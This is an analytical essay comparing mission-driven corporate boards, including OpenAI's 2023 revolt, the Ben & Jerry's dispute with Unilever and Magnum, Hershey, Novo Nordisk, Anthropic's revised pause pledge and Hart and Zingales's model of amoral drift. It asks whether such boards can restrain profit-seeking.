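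OpenAI's revolt suggests that staff win when the people with money want the same thing. Uber fits this pattern, since investors opposed the staff and the petition failed. So does the University of Virginia, where at least some donors sided with the faculty. Market Basket in 2014 does not fit, because the owners of most of the shares opposed the staff and still gave way. But Demoulas, the dismissed chief executive, and his sisters held nearly half the company, and lenders were willing to finance them. The cases therefore support a weaker claim, that staff can reinstate a chief executive against the owners' wishes only if someone has enough money to buy the owners out. Nobody offered that money when Market Basket's staff faced the same problem in 2025.

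The staff's ability to leave together or halt operations mattered enormously at Market Basket in 2014. Microsoft's job offer gave OpenAI's employees a similar threat. The supermarket's clerks had no such offer, but they could empty the shelves, and customers could shop elsewhere. In Virginia there was only talk of departures, and Google's employees didn't need to threaten anything. A small threat can be enough when the board or company has little to give up. Virginia's board only had to restore a contract, and Google gave up a council that had not yet done any work. OpenAI's staff demanded that the directors give up their seats, and it took a much larger threat to make them do so.

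The evidence is weakest on whether it helps a board to explain its decision. The boards at Virginia and OpenAI explained little and lost. Market Basket's board explained itself in 2025 and won, and at Uber months of public controversy had given staff a fair idea of why Kalanick was leaving. But Market Basket's board also had a reason in 2014, Demoulas's refusal to give the directors information, and it did not help. That refusal mattered far more to the board than to a clerk worried about a bonus. An explanation may help only if employees can see why the problem matters to them. It may also do nothing by itself, and just be something that well-prepared boards tend to have ready.

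The best-prepared board also had the strongest owners behind it, so it is unclear from these cases how far preparation would help a board without such owners, such as a self-perpetuating nonprofit board. OpenAI's directors could have copied some of what Market Basket's directors did in 2025, such as asking someone who knew the staff how they would react and settling on a reason they could publish. But they could not have made the same promise about pay, because Market Basket's profit-sharing came from company earnings that the board controlled, while OpenAI's employees were waiting for an outside investor to buy their shares.

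## Owners and mission boards: Ben & Jerry's, DeepMind, Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Market Basket's directors won in 2025 with the support of the owners of 61.2% of the shares. The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, were opposed by the consumer goods group Unilever, which owned every share. Unilever could not vote them out because it had given up that right when it bought the company in 2000. The dispute became public in July 2021, and by late January 2026 none of the independent directors was left on the board.

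Fried and Reiter give the fullest account of the case and name their main idea, "Ben & Jerry's risk", after it. They disclose that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, but not which side called him. They show little sympathy for the directors, whose chair they describe as "anti-Israel".

### The agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for progressive politics. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever (2000) announced an offer of $43.60 a share and valued the deal at $326 million.

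To secure the purchase, Unilever agreed to fill only two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of their group. Vermont law lets the owners of a closely held company restrict its board as they see fit, and this board had only the powers listed in the agreement.

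| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finance, operations and staff | The chief executive |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" but had to work with the chief executive |
| Licences to use the brand name | The board could block one that a majority reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity |
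| Charitable giving | The board |

The board could therefore forbid certain things but had no staff to carry out its decisions, because every employee ultimately answered to Unilever's chief executive. The agreement did seem to let the board enforce its rights, since Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the terms. In 2026 a federal judge took a much narrower view of which claims the independent directors could bring.

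For two decades the board and Unilever settled their differences in private. The board chose flavours that supported Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change, which probably cost Unilever little. It also won at least one argument about money. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont, but Unilever kept it open after the directors objected that closure would devastate the local economy. This account comes from the board's own court complaint, and Unilever might describe events differently. The directors considered suing several times in those years but never did.

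### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the board to stop those sales around 2014. In July 2020, two years after Anuradha Mittal became chair, the board told management to plan an end to distribution in the settlements. Zinger kept selling there. According to Fried and Reiter, he had little choice, since Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of their location. If so, Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel.

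On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced on its website that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It added that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that promise against the board's wishes. The directors held a majority on the board but could not control the company's website, so they disowned the promise in a statement to NBC.

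Fried and Reiter argue that the directors had gone beyond their mission, but the directors had a better case on the text than Fried and Reiter allow. The priorities listed in 2000 covered matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk. The company's articles also called the mission "nonpartisan", and Ben & Jerry's had agreed to help Unilever sell ice cream in Israel. But the same articles included eliminating injustice in "international communities", and the agreement expressly let the board block a licence that harmed the brand. The parties settled before any court ruled on the question.

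The cost to Unilever is also unclear. Fried and Reiter write that the company lost billions of dollars in market value during the conflict, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Its value fell by almost $10 billion in July 2021, but it had just published disappointing results, and the headline of the news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, but New York's fund held only $111 million of stock, less than 0.1% of the company's value of about $150 billion. Unilever probably suffered more from the lawsuits, the criticism by senators and the arrival of an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, who advised its chief executive to end the boycott.

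### Unilever's way round the board

Unilever ended the boycott before it began. Zinger had sued over the licence, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. He got the rights to the brand's Hebrew name and could register Arabic versions, but he did not get the English trademarks. The board could block a licence, so Unilever had in effect sold him the business instead. In July the directors sued, claiming that the deal broke the 2000 agreement and conflicted with the company's "core values", as Fortune (2022) reported.

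Fried and Reiter conclude from this outcome that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim. Zinger had needed the company's consent to continue as a licensee, but as an owner he no longer needed anyone's. If the directors had done nothing, though, he would presumably have kept selling in the territories. By acting, they lost the chance to stop him later, which is a real loss but a smaller one than his change from licensee to owner suggests.

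The directors still had some bargaining power, because a lawsuit kept the quarrel in the news. Unilever settled with them in December 2022, promising two payments of $2.5 million each for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. A later amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years for Palestinian almonds or their growers. Paid in full, the settlement would cost Unilever at least $25 million.

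The settlement led to another dispute when Unilever rejected the groups that Mittal chose. In March 2024 an arbitrator found Unilever's first refusal reasonable. The directors sued again that November. They also accused Unilever of blocking four attempts to speak about Israel on social media and later of suppressing statements about Donald Trump. Unilever denied their claims.

Meanwhile, Unilever used its control over money. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity whose trustees included some of the directors, received about $5 million a year from the company. In 2025 Unilever demanded an audit and then stopped the payments, saying the trustees had resisted "basic oversight". The foundation later joined the directors' lawsuit to recover the funding, according to McQuiston's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (2026).

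OpenAI's directors had full control of their company but depended on its employees. The Ben & Jerry's directors controlled neither the staff nor the budget, so Unilever did not need a revolt to defeat them and could keep selling ice cream during the legal dispute. This partly explains why the OpenAI dispute lasted five days and the Ben & Jerry's dispute lasted more than four years.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

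In December 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept 19.9% of it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum immediately changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, including years already served. As a result, Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, could not continue, and neither could Daryn Dodson or Jennifer Henderson.

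Magnum also required directors to sign its code of business conduct, and the remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported on January 23 that six of the eight members had gone. The two who remained had links to the parent company and Unilever.

The 2000 agreement had protected the directors against dismissal, but Magnum changed the conditions for holding a seat instead of dismissing anyone. It set a nine-year limit on service and counted past years, which immediately removed the chair and two of her colleagues. A limit that counted only future service would have been hard to object to, since many companies have something similar.

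The removals also stopped the directors from choosing their successors, because no Class I director remained to elect a new one. In August 2026 the company announced three new Class I directors: Nora Benavidez, a civil rights lawyer; Michael McAfee, who runs the organization PolicyLink; and Eva Schulte, who runs an environmental charity (ESG Post, *Ben & Jerry’s appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*). ESG Dive reports that they joined the chief executive and one other director on a board of five. Cohen says the company added them improperly, but a Ben & Jerry's spokesperson told Wells-Spackman that the appointments followed the merger agreement (*Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

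### Who may sue

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He based the ruling on who had the right to sue, holding that the agreement did not let the Class I directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that the court acknowledged that the limits on the directors' power to sue were "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board.

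On this reading, the board was responsible for the mission but could not sue in the company's name when the owner interfered. This is a serious weakness in a structure meant to restrain the owner. An owner that controls the staff and the money can do as it likes until someone with the right to sue stops it, and here the owner was the only shareholder, so no other shareholder could sue.

The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed settlement payments on their own behalf. Magnum, which has replaced Unilever as the main defendant, filed counterclaims against Mittal on September 4. It accuses her of abusive conduct, appointing friends to the board and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her lawyers call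 this character assassination. She has sued both companies for defamation in California, and they are asking that court to dismiss the case.

Whether the new board still serves the mission is harder to judge. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Ben & Jerry's had recently taken stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and was running an anti-authoritarian campaign called "Fudge Fascism". Cohen says the brand has shied away from criticizing the Trump administration, a claim that is hard to reconcile with that campaign. But the spokesperson's list does not include Gaza, the subject on which the old directors and the owner disagreed most. A better test would be whether the new directors block something Magnum wants to do, but there has been little time for such a case to arise.

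Cohen and Greenfield are exploring a deal that would separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that Magnum says Ben & Jerry's is not for sale. Market Basket's majority owners sold in 2014 because a walkout was destroying the value of their shares. Cohen has no comparable threat. Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reports that he said all he could do was try to raise public pressure on Magnum to sell.

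### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

The sellers of Ben & Jerry's obtained their protections as part of the sale, but the founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, were still seeking theirs years later. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had long been negotiating with Google for more autonomy. One idea was a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in April 2021.

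Google already owned DeepMind and funded its research, at a loss of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. An independent structure would have required Google to give up control it had bought, and DeepMind had little to offer in return. Its researchers were as hard to replace as OpenAI's, but that would have given DeepMind leverage only if many of them had been willing to leave over corporate structure. The Journal relied on people familiar with the talks, so the public knows little about the terms offered or how close the two sides came to an agreement.

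Founders therefore have the most bargaining power over governance before they sell, while the buyer still needs their consent. Even then, the wording of the agreement matters. Unilever's promises to Ben & Jerry's in 2000 were generous on many points but weak on enforcement.

### Foundations that own companies for income

Some charitable trusts and foundations have controlled large companies for decades without a conflict like the one at Ben & Jerry's. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg (2026) distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls to fund its own work from those it controls to make sure they behave in a certain way. Fried and Reiter place The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, in the first group and OpenAI in the second.

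A charitable trust that supports a school for children in need holds roughly 80% of Hershey's votes and appoints every director. Its trustees choose their own successors, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, but they have a duty to keep funding the school. Fried and Reiter conclude that the trustees would breach this duty by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first. The trust's interests are therefore broadly the same as those of other investors.

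This alignment did not prevent a revolt. In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell the trust's controlling stake to diversify its investments. Employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, campaigned against the sale, fearing for jobs and the town. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, took their side and obtained a court order halting it. The trustees abandoned the sale in September.

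Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, measured investors' reactions with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return expected from the market's movement. The shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale, an abnormal gain of more than 25%. After the trustees abandoned the sale, the shares fell to $65, an abnormal loss of nearly 12%. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. They put the trust's own loss at roughly $850 million, consistent with its holding of just under a third of the shares.

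They conclude that the attorney general harmed the children he was supposed to protect. The share prices support the claim that the school gave up a great deal of money, but they are weaker evidence that Hershey was badly run under the trust, because a rival confectioner might have paid a high price just for the savings from combining two businesses. Share prices also leave out what the town would have lost if a buyer had closed the factories there.

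The trustees lost in about eight weeks, although they had most of the votes and a legal duty that favoured the sale. Their opponents had the support of a public official who could go to court, so they did not need shares or a competing job offer. The official used his authority over charities to protect local jobs, although that was not the trust's purpose.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic. One of the foundation's four stated objectives is to provide a stable basis for the company's commercial and research activities. The other three are to support medical research, research at Danish diabetes hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter point out that the foundation can achieve the first just by keeping control, which protects the company from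 takeovers, but that the other three depend on a steady flow of cash. They quote Eldar and Ørberg's view that the foundation owns the company "primarily for profit".

In October 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave because the board and the foundation had failed to agree on the board's future membership. The directors wanted to add new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change. On November 14, shareholders elected replacements, including a new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who also chaired the foundation. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak.

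The foundation held about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes, so the other shareholders could not have stopped it. Unlike OpenAI's directors, it explained its purpose before the vote and had a successor ready who knew the company well. But it used its power to improve commercial results, and although other shareholders may have disliked its methods, they also wanted the share price to recover. Danish employees can also raise objections formally through directors they elect, up to half the number that shareholders elect.

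### How foundation-owned companies perform

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to allow a statistical comparison. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) starts from earlier research that found these companies about as profitable on average as companies with ordinary investors. This was puzzling because the people who run a foundation cannot keep its profits, and economists would normally expect people with no money at stake to supervise a business badly.

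Hansmann and Thomsen compared just over a hundred foundation-owned companies on "managerial distance", their measure of how separate a foundation's board is from the company's managers. Companies with more distance tended to perform better. This may be because trustees who do not run the business judge it by its results, more as outside owners would, and find it easier to replace managers who fail.

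The finding is a correlation, and well-run foundations may be more likely to set up a separate board. It still gives reason to question the arrangements at Novo Nordisk, where the same person now chairs both boards, and at OpenAI, where Fried and Reiter report that all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Close links help a mission board learn what is happening inside the company, but they also make its members partly responsible for the decisions they are supposed to check.

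The study measures financial performance, so it provides little evidence on whether a foundation can make a company give up profit. A foundation that successfully held back a harmful but profitable product would look like a poor owner in such data.

### Strong control or an absence of conflict?

Ownership gives a foundation a reason to care about profit. If Novo Nordisk gives up $100 million in profit, its foundation, which owns 28% of the shares, loses $28 million and has less to spend on research. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lost no money from their decisions, since Unilever owned all the shares. This left them freer to pursue the mission, but it gave Unilever a stronger reason to get rid of them. The OpenAI Foundation also owns a large stake in its company, but its mission, unlike that of Hershey's trust, may require it to stop a profitable product.

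The foundations survived partly because of their legal strength. Investors cannot vote out the trustees at Hershey or the foundation's board at Novo Nordisk, and a bidder cannot buy control without their agreement. The owner of Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, could change the bylaws, and that change will stand unless a court reverses it. A mission board with a majority of the votes would have been much harder to remove this way.

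But a majority of votes protects a foundation only against other shareholders, and no foundation in these cases used its votes to impose a large loss on investors and employees for the sake of the mission. At Novo Nordisk the foundation acted to restore profits. At Hershey the trust also acted in its financial interest, and people without votes defeated it. Like Patagonia, the German manufacturer Bosch and the browser developer Mozilla avoid the conflict by having no outside investors, but an AI company could hardly afford to do without them.

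The long history of foundation ownership is therefore weak evidence that a mission board could stop a valuable AI release. Most of it comes from companies where commercial success pays for the mission. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades without an open fight, which an observer in 2020 could easily have taken as proof that its independent board was secure.

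## Capture, gradual drift or legitimate accountability

A mission board can lose control of a company abruptly, through capture, or gradually, without open conflict. In the gradual case, its members may keep their seats but approve one profitable exception after another, until their powers no longer restrain the company. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) calls this kind of decline "amoral drift".

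Pressure on a board can also be justified. Suppose the directors of the invented company Larkfield dismiss the chief executive because of an email that turns out to be forged. The staff threaten to leave, and the directors reinstate her. The staff have money at stake, but their pressure corrects a mistake, and the board can still stop an unsafe release.

A self-perpetuating board may need correction by employees and investors more than an ordinary board does, since no voters can remove careless or mistaken directors. Hart and Zingales think that entrenching a board of like-minded people works well at charities, where most decisions concern how to allocate money, but does more harm in a business, because nobody can then remove incompetent managers. Anyone who calls the defeat of OpenAI's board "capture" therefore has to show that it was more than the rough correction of a bad decision.

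### How a company drifts

In Hart and Zingales's model, a listed company chooses between a clean way of working and a dirty one. With the figures from their own example, the choice looks like this:

| | Profit | Damage to outsiders | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Dirty | 150 | 60 | 90 |

A shareholder who feels responsible for the choice gives the damage some weight λ, between 0 and 1. She votes for clean if 100 > 150 − 60λ, that is, if λ is more than 5/6. Suppose most shareholders have a λ of 0.9. The dirty option is then worth 150 − 54 = 96 to them, so they would vote for clean.

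The company can still end up dirty:

1. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at 120. He says that if he gets a majority, he will force out everyone who has not sold, at 110.
2. Each shareholder considers her own few shares. If the bid fails, she gains by having sold at 120, because she can buy back at 100. If it succeeds, she gets 120 by selling now and only 110 by waiting.
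3. Her shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she feels hardly any responsibility for the pollution and leaves it out of her calculation. She sells, and so do the others. The bidder pays 120 for a company that he can make worth 150.
4. Directors can see this coming. If they want to stay in control, they adopt the dirty option themselves before a bidder appears.

An ethical buyer can't profitably reverse the process, because they would have to pay 150 for the dirty company and it would be worth 100 once they had cleaned it up.

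Hart and Zingales doubt that takeovers still have this effect in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and many boards have "poison pills", which in effect make a bidder win a shareholder vote first. They think drift may persist because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximize the share price. Shareholders who get a real say do not always push towards profit. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it for policies that may reduce a company's value.

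### Drift at a private AI company

Most of the model's assumptions don't hold for OpenAI. In 2023 no bidder could buy control, because the nonprofit held it. Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company, too large a stake for it to assume that its own choices made no difference. The directors also appear to have owed investors no duty, whereas the model assumes that directors misunderstand the duty they owe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* keeps Hart and Zingales's term "amoral drift" but attributes the pressure to employees and suppliers with a share in future profits.

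Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who first applied the idea to AI companies, pointed to another way of taking one over. According to a Jotwell review of his article, when Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, it was in effect offering to "buy" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The reasoning about small shareholders also applies to the employees who received this offer. An engineer might vote to keep a safety rule but still take a job at a company that lacks it, because her departure alone will not decide whether the rule survives. If hundreds of engineers reason this way, together they can end a rule that most of them would have voted to keep.

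Tallarita doubts that stricter founding documents would solve the problem, because a company that completely ruled out pursuing profit would attract less capital than rivals that left the question vague. He allows that a watertight design may be possible, but Board Agenda quotes him as saying in December 2023 that nobody had yet come up with one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge that had set it apart from its rivals. It had previously paused work on any model that could be classified as dangerous, but said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter quote. They attribute the change to competition.

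The exception reflects the argument that once a rival has released an equally capable model, a pause at Anthropic no longer prevents the danger. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that if only one or two companies have mission boards, other companies will rush to take up the profitable projects that these boards turn down.

Hart and Zingales's figures show how a company could reach this decision without caring any less about harm. Suppose the dirty option again earns 50 more and does 60 of damage, but a rival is already doing 50 of that damage, so holding back prevents only 10. A director would prefer the clean option only if λ, the weight they give harm to strangers relative to profit, were above 50/10, or 5. Since λ cannot be more than 1, even a director who counts that harm as fully as profit would choose the dirty option.

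But every company can use this argument. If two laboratories each continue because the other has a comparable model, neither stops, even if both would have preferred a joint pause. A promise to pause also matters most when rivals are close, because a company is then under the greatest pressure to continue, and Anthropic's exception removes the promise in that situation.

The change looks like drift in some respects, because nobody defeated a board and a commitment became weaker when keeping it would have hurt Anthropic financially. It could equally be an honest judgement that the old rule had stopped working. Anthropic's financial interest and its safety argument both favoured the change, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which of them drove it. The motive would be easier to judge if Anthropic had a dangerous model that no competitor could match. Anthropic would then have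 to give up a valuable lead to pause, and it could not use the exception to justify continuing.

### The case for calling 2023 capture

The argument that OpenAI's board was a victim of capture has four premises:

1. The board acted within its authority and for its purpose.
2. Pressure unrelated to that purpose reversed its decision.
3. The people who applied the pressure had money at stake.
4. The mission ended up less protected.

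Former and current directors argued over much of this in public in May 2024. Toner and McCauley published an essay in The Economist on May 26. Business Insider reports that they stood by the dismissal and wrote that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, so outside regulation was necessary. They also worried about how profit incentives shaped the companies' behaviour (Anderson, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement, replied four days later and defended Altman as "highly forthcoming" (Business Insider, *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman*, 2024).

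Nobody seriously disputes that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. Toner wrote after leaving the board that the decision was about its "ability to effectively supervise the company", not about slowing down the company's work (Fortune, 2023). In a podcast interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said he had also not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

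Taylor and Summers answered that, according to WilmerHale's review, the dismissal did not result from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Toner had already denied wanting to slow the company down, so this does not contradict her. The two sides disagree about whether a board can protect the mission when it does not trust its chief executive. Toner's position is more convincing because Altman was the directors' main source of information.

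Taylor and Summers had a better answer to Toner's complaint that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They replied that the underlying model had been out for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen the success of what was then a research project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

A more damaging objection is that a board serves its purpose only if it takes care, and this one relied heavily on second-hand evidence. A 2023 commentary from the business school IMD described "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the affair. That would have been a good reason to reopen the decision, but it does not show that the directors were pursuing some other purpose.

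**Unrelated pressure.** Many employees said they were defending the mission, and Campbell's testimony makes that claim believable for at least some of them. Taylor stressed in a statement for the same podcast that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation.

Toner replied to this kind of argument in the interview. She said staff had heard early on that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back at once with a new board of his choosing. Some employees, she said, were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, others loved their teams or cared about the work, and people who had had bad experiences with Altman were afraid to oppose his return. Toner was an outside director defending her own decision, so her account of what employees felt calls for some caution.

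Even if the board's reasons had been excellent, investors and Microsoft would still have wanted to save the company. Some employees might have changed their minds, since the lack of an explanation was one of their main complaints. The premise that the pressure did not depend on the board's reasons is therefore well supported for the investors but only partly supported for the staff.

The employees clearly had money at stake, but whether that undermines their objection is less clear. Nearly everyone at a startup owns shares, so if shareholders couldn't legitimately object, almost no employee could ever challenge the board, however badly it behaved. Sutskever also had a stake, yet he voted for the dismissal.

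However, capture does not require greed. OpenAI had given control to directors with little or no equity so that equity holders would not have the final say, but in November 2023 the shareholders, including employees, prevailed over the board.

The most disputed premise is that the mission became less protected. IMD noted that the three directors who lost their seats were all known for their concern about AI's possible harms. Toner and McCauley pointed to the departure of senior staff who focused on safety.

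The company's next attempt to reorganize is stronger evidence. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would keep a significant shareholding but give up control. Fried and Reiter report that one apparent motive was money from the Japanese investor SoftBank, which wanted the cap on profits removed. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI abandoned the proposal to end the nonprofit's control. Within about a year of the revolt, the company had proposed giving up the power that the old board had tried to use, and public officials did more than the new board to preserve it.

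However, the nonprofit kept that power, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Some of the damage to safety may also predate the revolt. In May 2024 Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over "the past years", which would include a period when Toner and McCauley were on the board. If he was right, the old board had already failed to prevent some drift.

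The answer also depends on what the settlement is compared with. The mission was better protected after the settlement than it would have been if the whole staff had moved to Microsoft, but it had fewer defenders than in the week before the dismissal. That earlier week is the fairer baseline, because giving in to any sufficiently bad threat looks like an improvement when compared with the threatened outcome.

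Together, the premises show that people with a financial stake defeated a board that was trying, however clumsily, to do its job. But the board's powers may still serve the mission, depending on how the new directors use them.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter blame the directors. They argue that mission boards may do too much, because investors cannot replace the directors and no pay scheme can reward them for a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. The directors may therefore harm investors and also defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter also accept the more usual criticism that such boards can do too little, because the company needs its investors, partners, founders and staff.

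They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's and again at OpenAI, where the crisis nearly wiped out the investors, and safety-minded executives later left. They conclude that guardians "can be worse than useless" and doubt that either crisis would have occurred if the directors had answered to people with value at risk.

A board that nobody can remove may misread its mission or pursue it so badly that doing nothing would have been better. This is a gap in the argument about capture, which assumes that protecting a mission board also protects its mission.

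Only two companies have had guardians whom investors had no power to remove, which is thin evidence that such guardians tend to fail. Even if only half of all such boards eventually failed, a sample of two would contain two failures a quarter of the time. Counting companies also leaves out the two decades in which Ben & Jerry's had no open conflict. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have just two cases and say they do not know whether society is better off with such guardians at OpenAI.

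Lasting harm to OpenAI's investors is also hard to find. Their investments were at serious risk for several days, but the delayed share sale went through at close to the planned price, and the company's valuation has since risen about tenfold.

The larger difficulty is that Fried and Reiter treat the outcome as the guardians' own failure, and so may be blaming the board for what its opponents did. The dismissal would have put someone else in charge of OpenAI, but the revolt brought Altman back and removed most of the directors who had voted against him. If the company became less safe because of who returned and who left, the people who organized the revolt share the responsibility.

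A competent board anticipates resistance, and OpenAI's directors badly misjudged their staff. But boards that answer to investors make the same mistake, as Market Basket's did in 2014. OpenAI's crisis may therefore have had more to do with poor preparation than with the lack of shareholders to elect the board.

Directors chosen by OpenAI's investors would probably have kept Altman in place. That would have avoided the crisis but left him without an independent check.

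Fried and Reiter's forecast puts them closer to those who think the board was captured. They doubt that OpenAI's current directors will soon repeat what their predecessors did, because whoever chose them presumably expected them to behave differently, and because engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. The directors may even be tempted to put profit or growth ahead of the mission. If this is right, the lasting effect of the revolt was to replace an overactive board with one that is likely to do too little.

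### How an observer could tell

One way to judge whether a board was legitimately held to account is to check whether both sides' reasons were heard. People who correct a board show it where it went wrong and give it a chance to answer. At OpenAI, both sides did badly on this test. The directors never gave the staff a detailed explanation, and the staff demanded their resignations without having seen the evidence. WilmerHale examined that evidence only after Altman had returned, so the board's decision to fire him was reversed before anyone had tested whether it was right.

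It also matters who chose the successors. If the people who forced out a board also pick its replacement, the new directors owe them their seats. The record at OpenAI is mixed, since Altman and Nadella discussed candidates beforehand but the old directors cast the votes. Toner said staff had been told to expect a completely new board chosen by Altman, and that the settlement did not produce one.

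This question doesn't help identify drift, because the same directors may remain throughout. The best evidence of drift is a series of changes to the company's rules. One relaxed commitment, such as Anthropic's, may be a reasonable response to new facts. Drift is the more likely explanation if a company loosens its commitments whenever they become expensive and never tightens one at a cost to itself.

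The most informative test is whether the board uses its powers afterwards. A delay that management wanted anyway proves little. Stronger evidence would be a decision that held even though it cost the company money and the chief executive, the investors or most of the staff opposed it. Outsiders could easily miss such a case, because managers may quietly withdraw a plan once they learn that the directors will reject it. Outsiders could judge the board more fairly if the company published what its safety committee had required and whether management had agreed.

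## Rules for appointing and removing the board at OpenAI and Anthropic

A board can overrule management only while the people who dislike its decisions cannot replace it. OpenAI rewrote its rules for appointing and removing directors in October 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its own in autumn 2026 as it prepared to go public. At both companies, ordinary investors have little say over most of the directors. But Anthropic's rules let other people overrule the trust that chooses those directors, while OpenAI's rules have no similar provision.

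### Why OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI said that its December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control would bring "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its directors could not carry out the plan without approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Fried and Reiter explain that Delaware's attorney general has authority because OpenAI incorporated the nonprofit there, and California's does because the organization has significant operations in the state. In a May 2025 notice to employees, OpenAI attributed the change of plan to conversations with "civic leaders" and the two attorneys general's offices.

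Investors still got the financial change they wanted, an end to the cap on their returns. Ending the cap doesn't change the directors' legal powers, but it gives shareholders more reason to resist the directors. Shareholders would have lost nothing if the board gave up profits above the cap, whereas now any large profit it gives up costs every shareholder money, including employees.

### OpenAI's rules since October 2025

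On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Ownership changed as follows:

| | Before | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 49% of the operating company | 27% |
| The nonprofit | Part of the holding company that owned the other 51% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company reaches a set valuation |
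| Employees and other investors | The rest of the holding company | 47% |
| Limit on returns | A fixed multiple of the investment | None |

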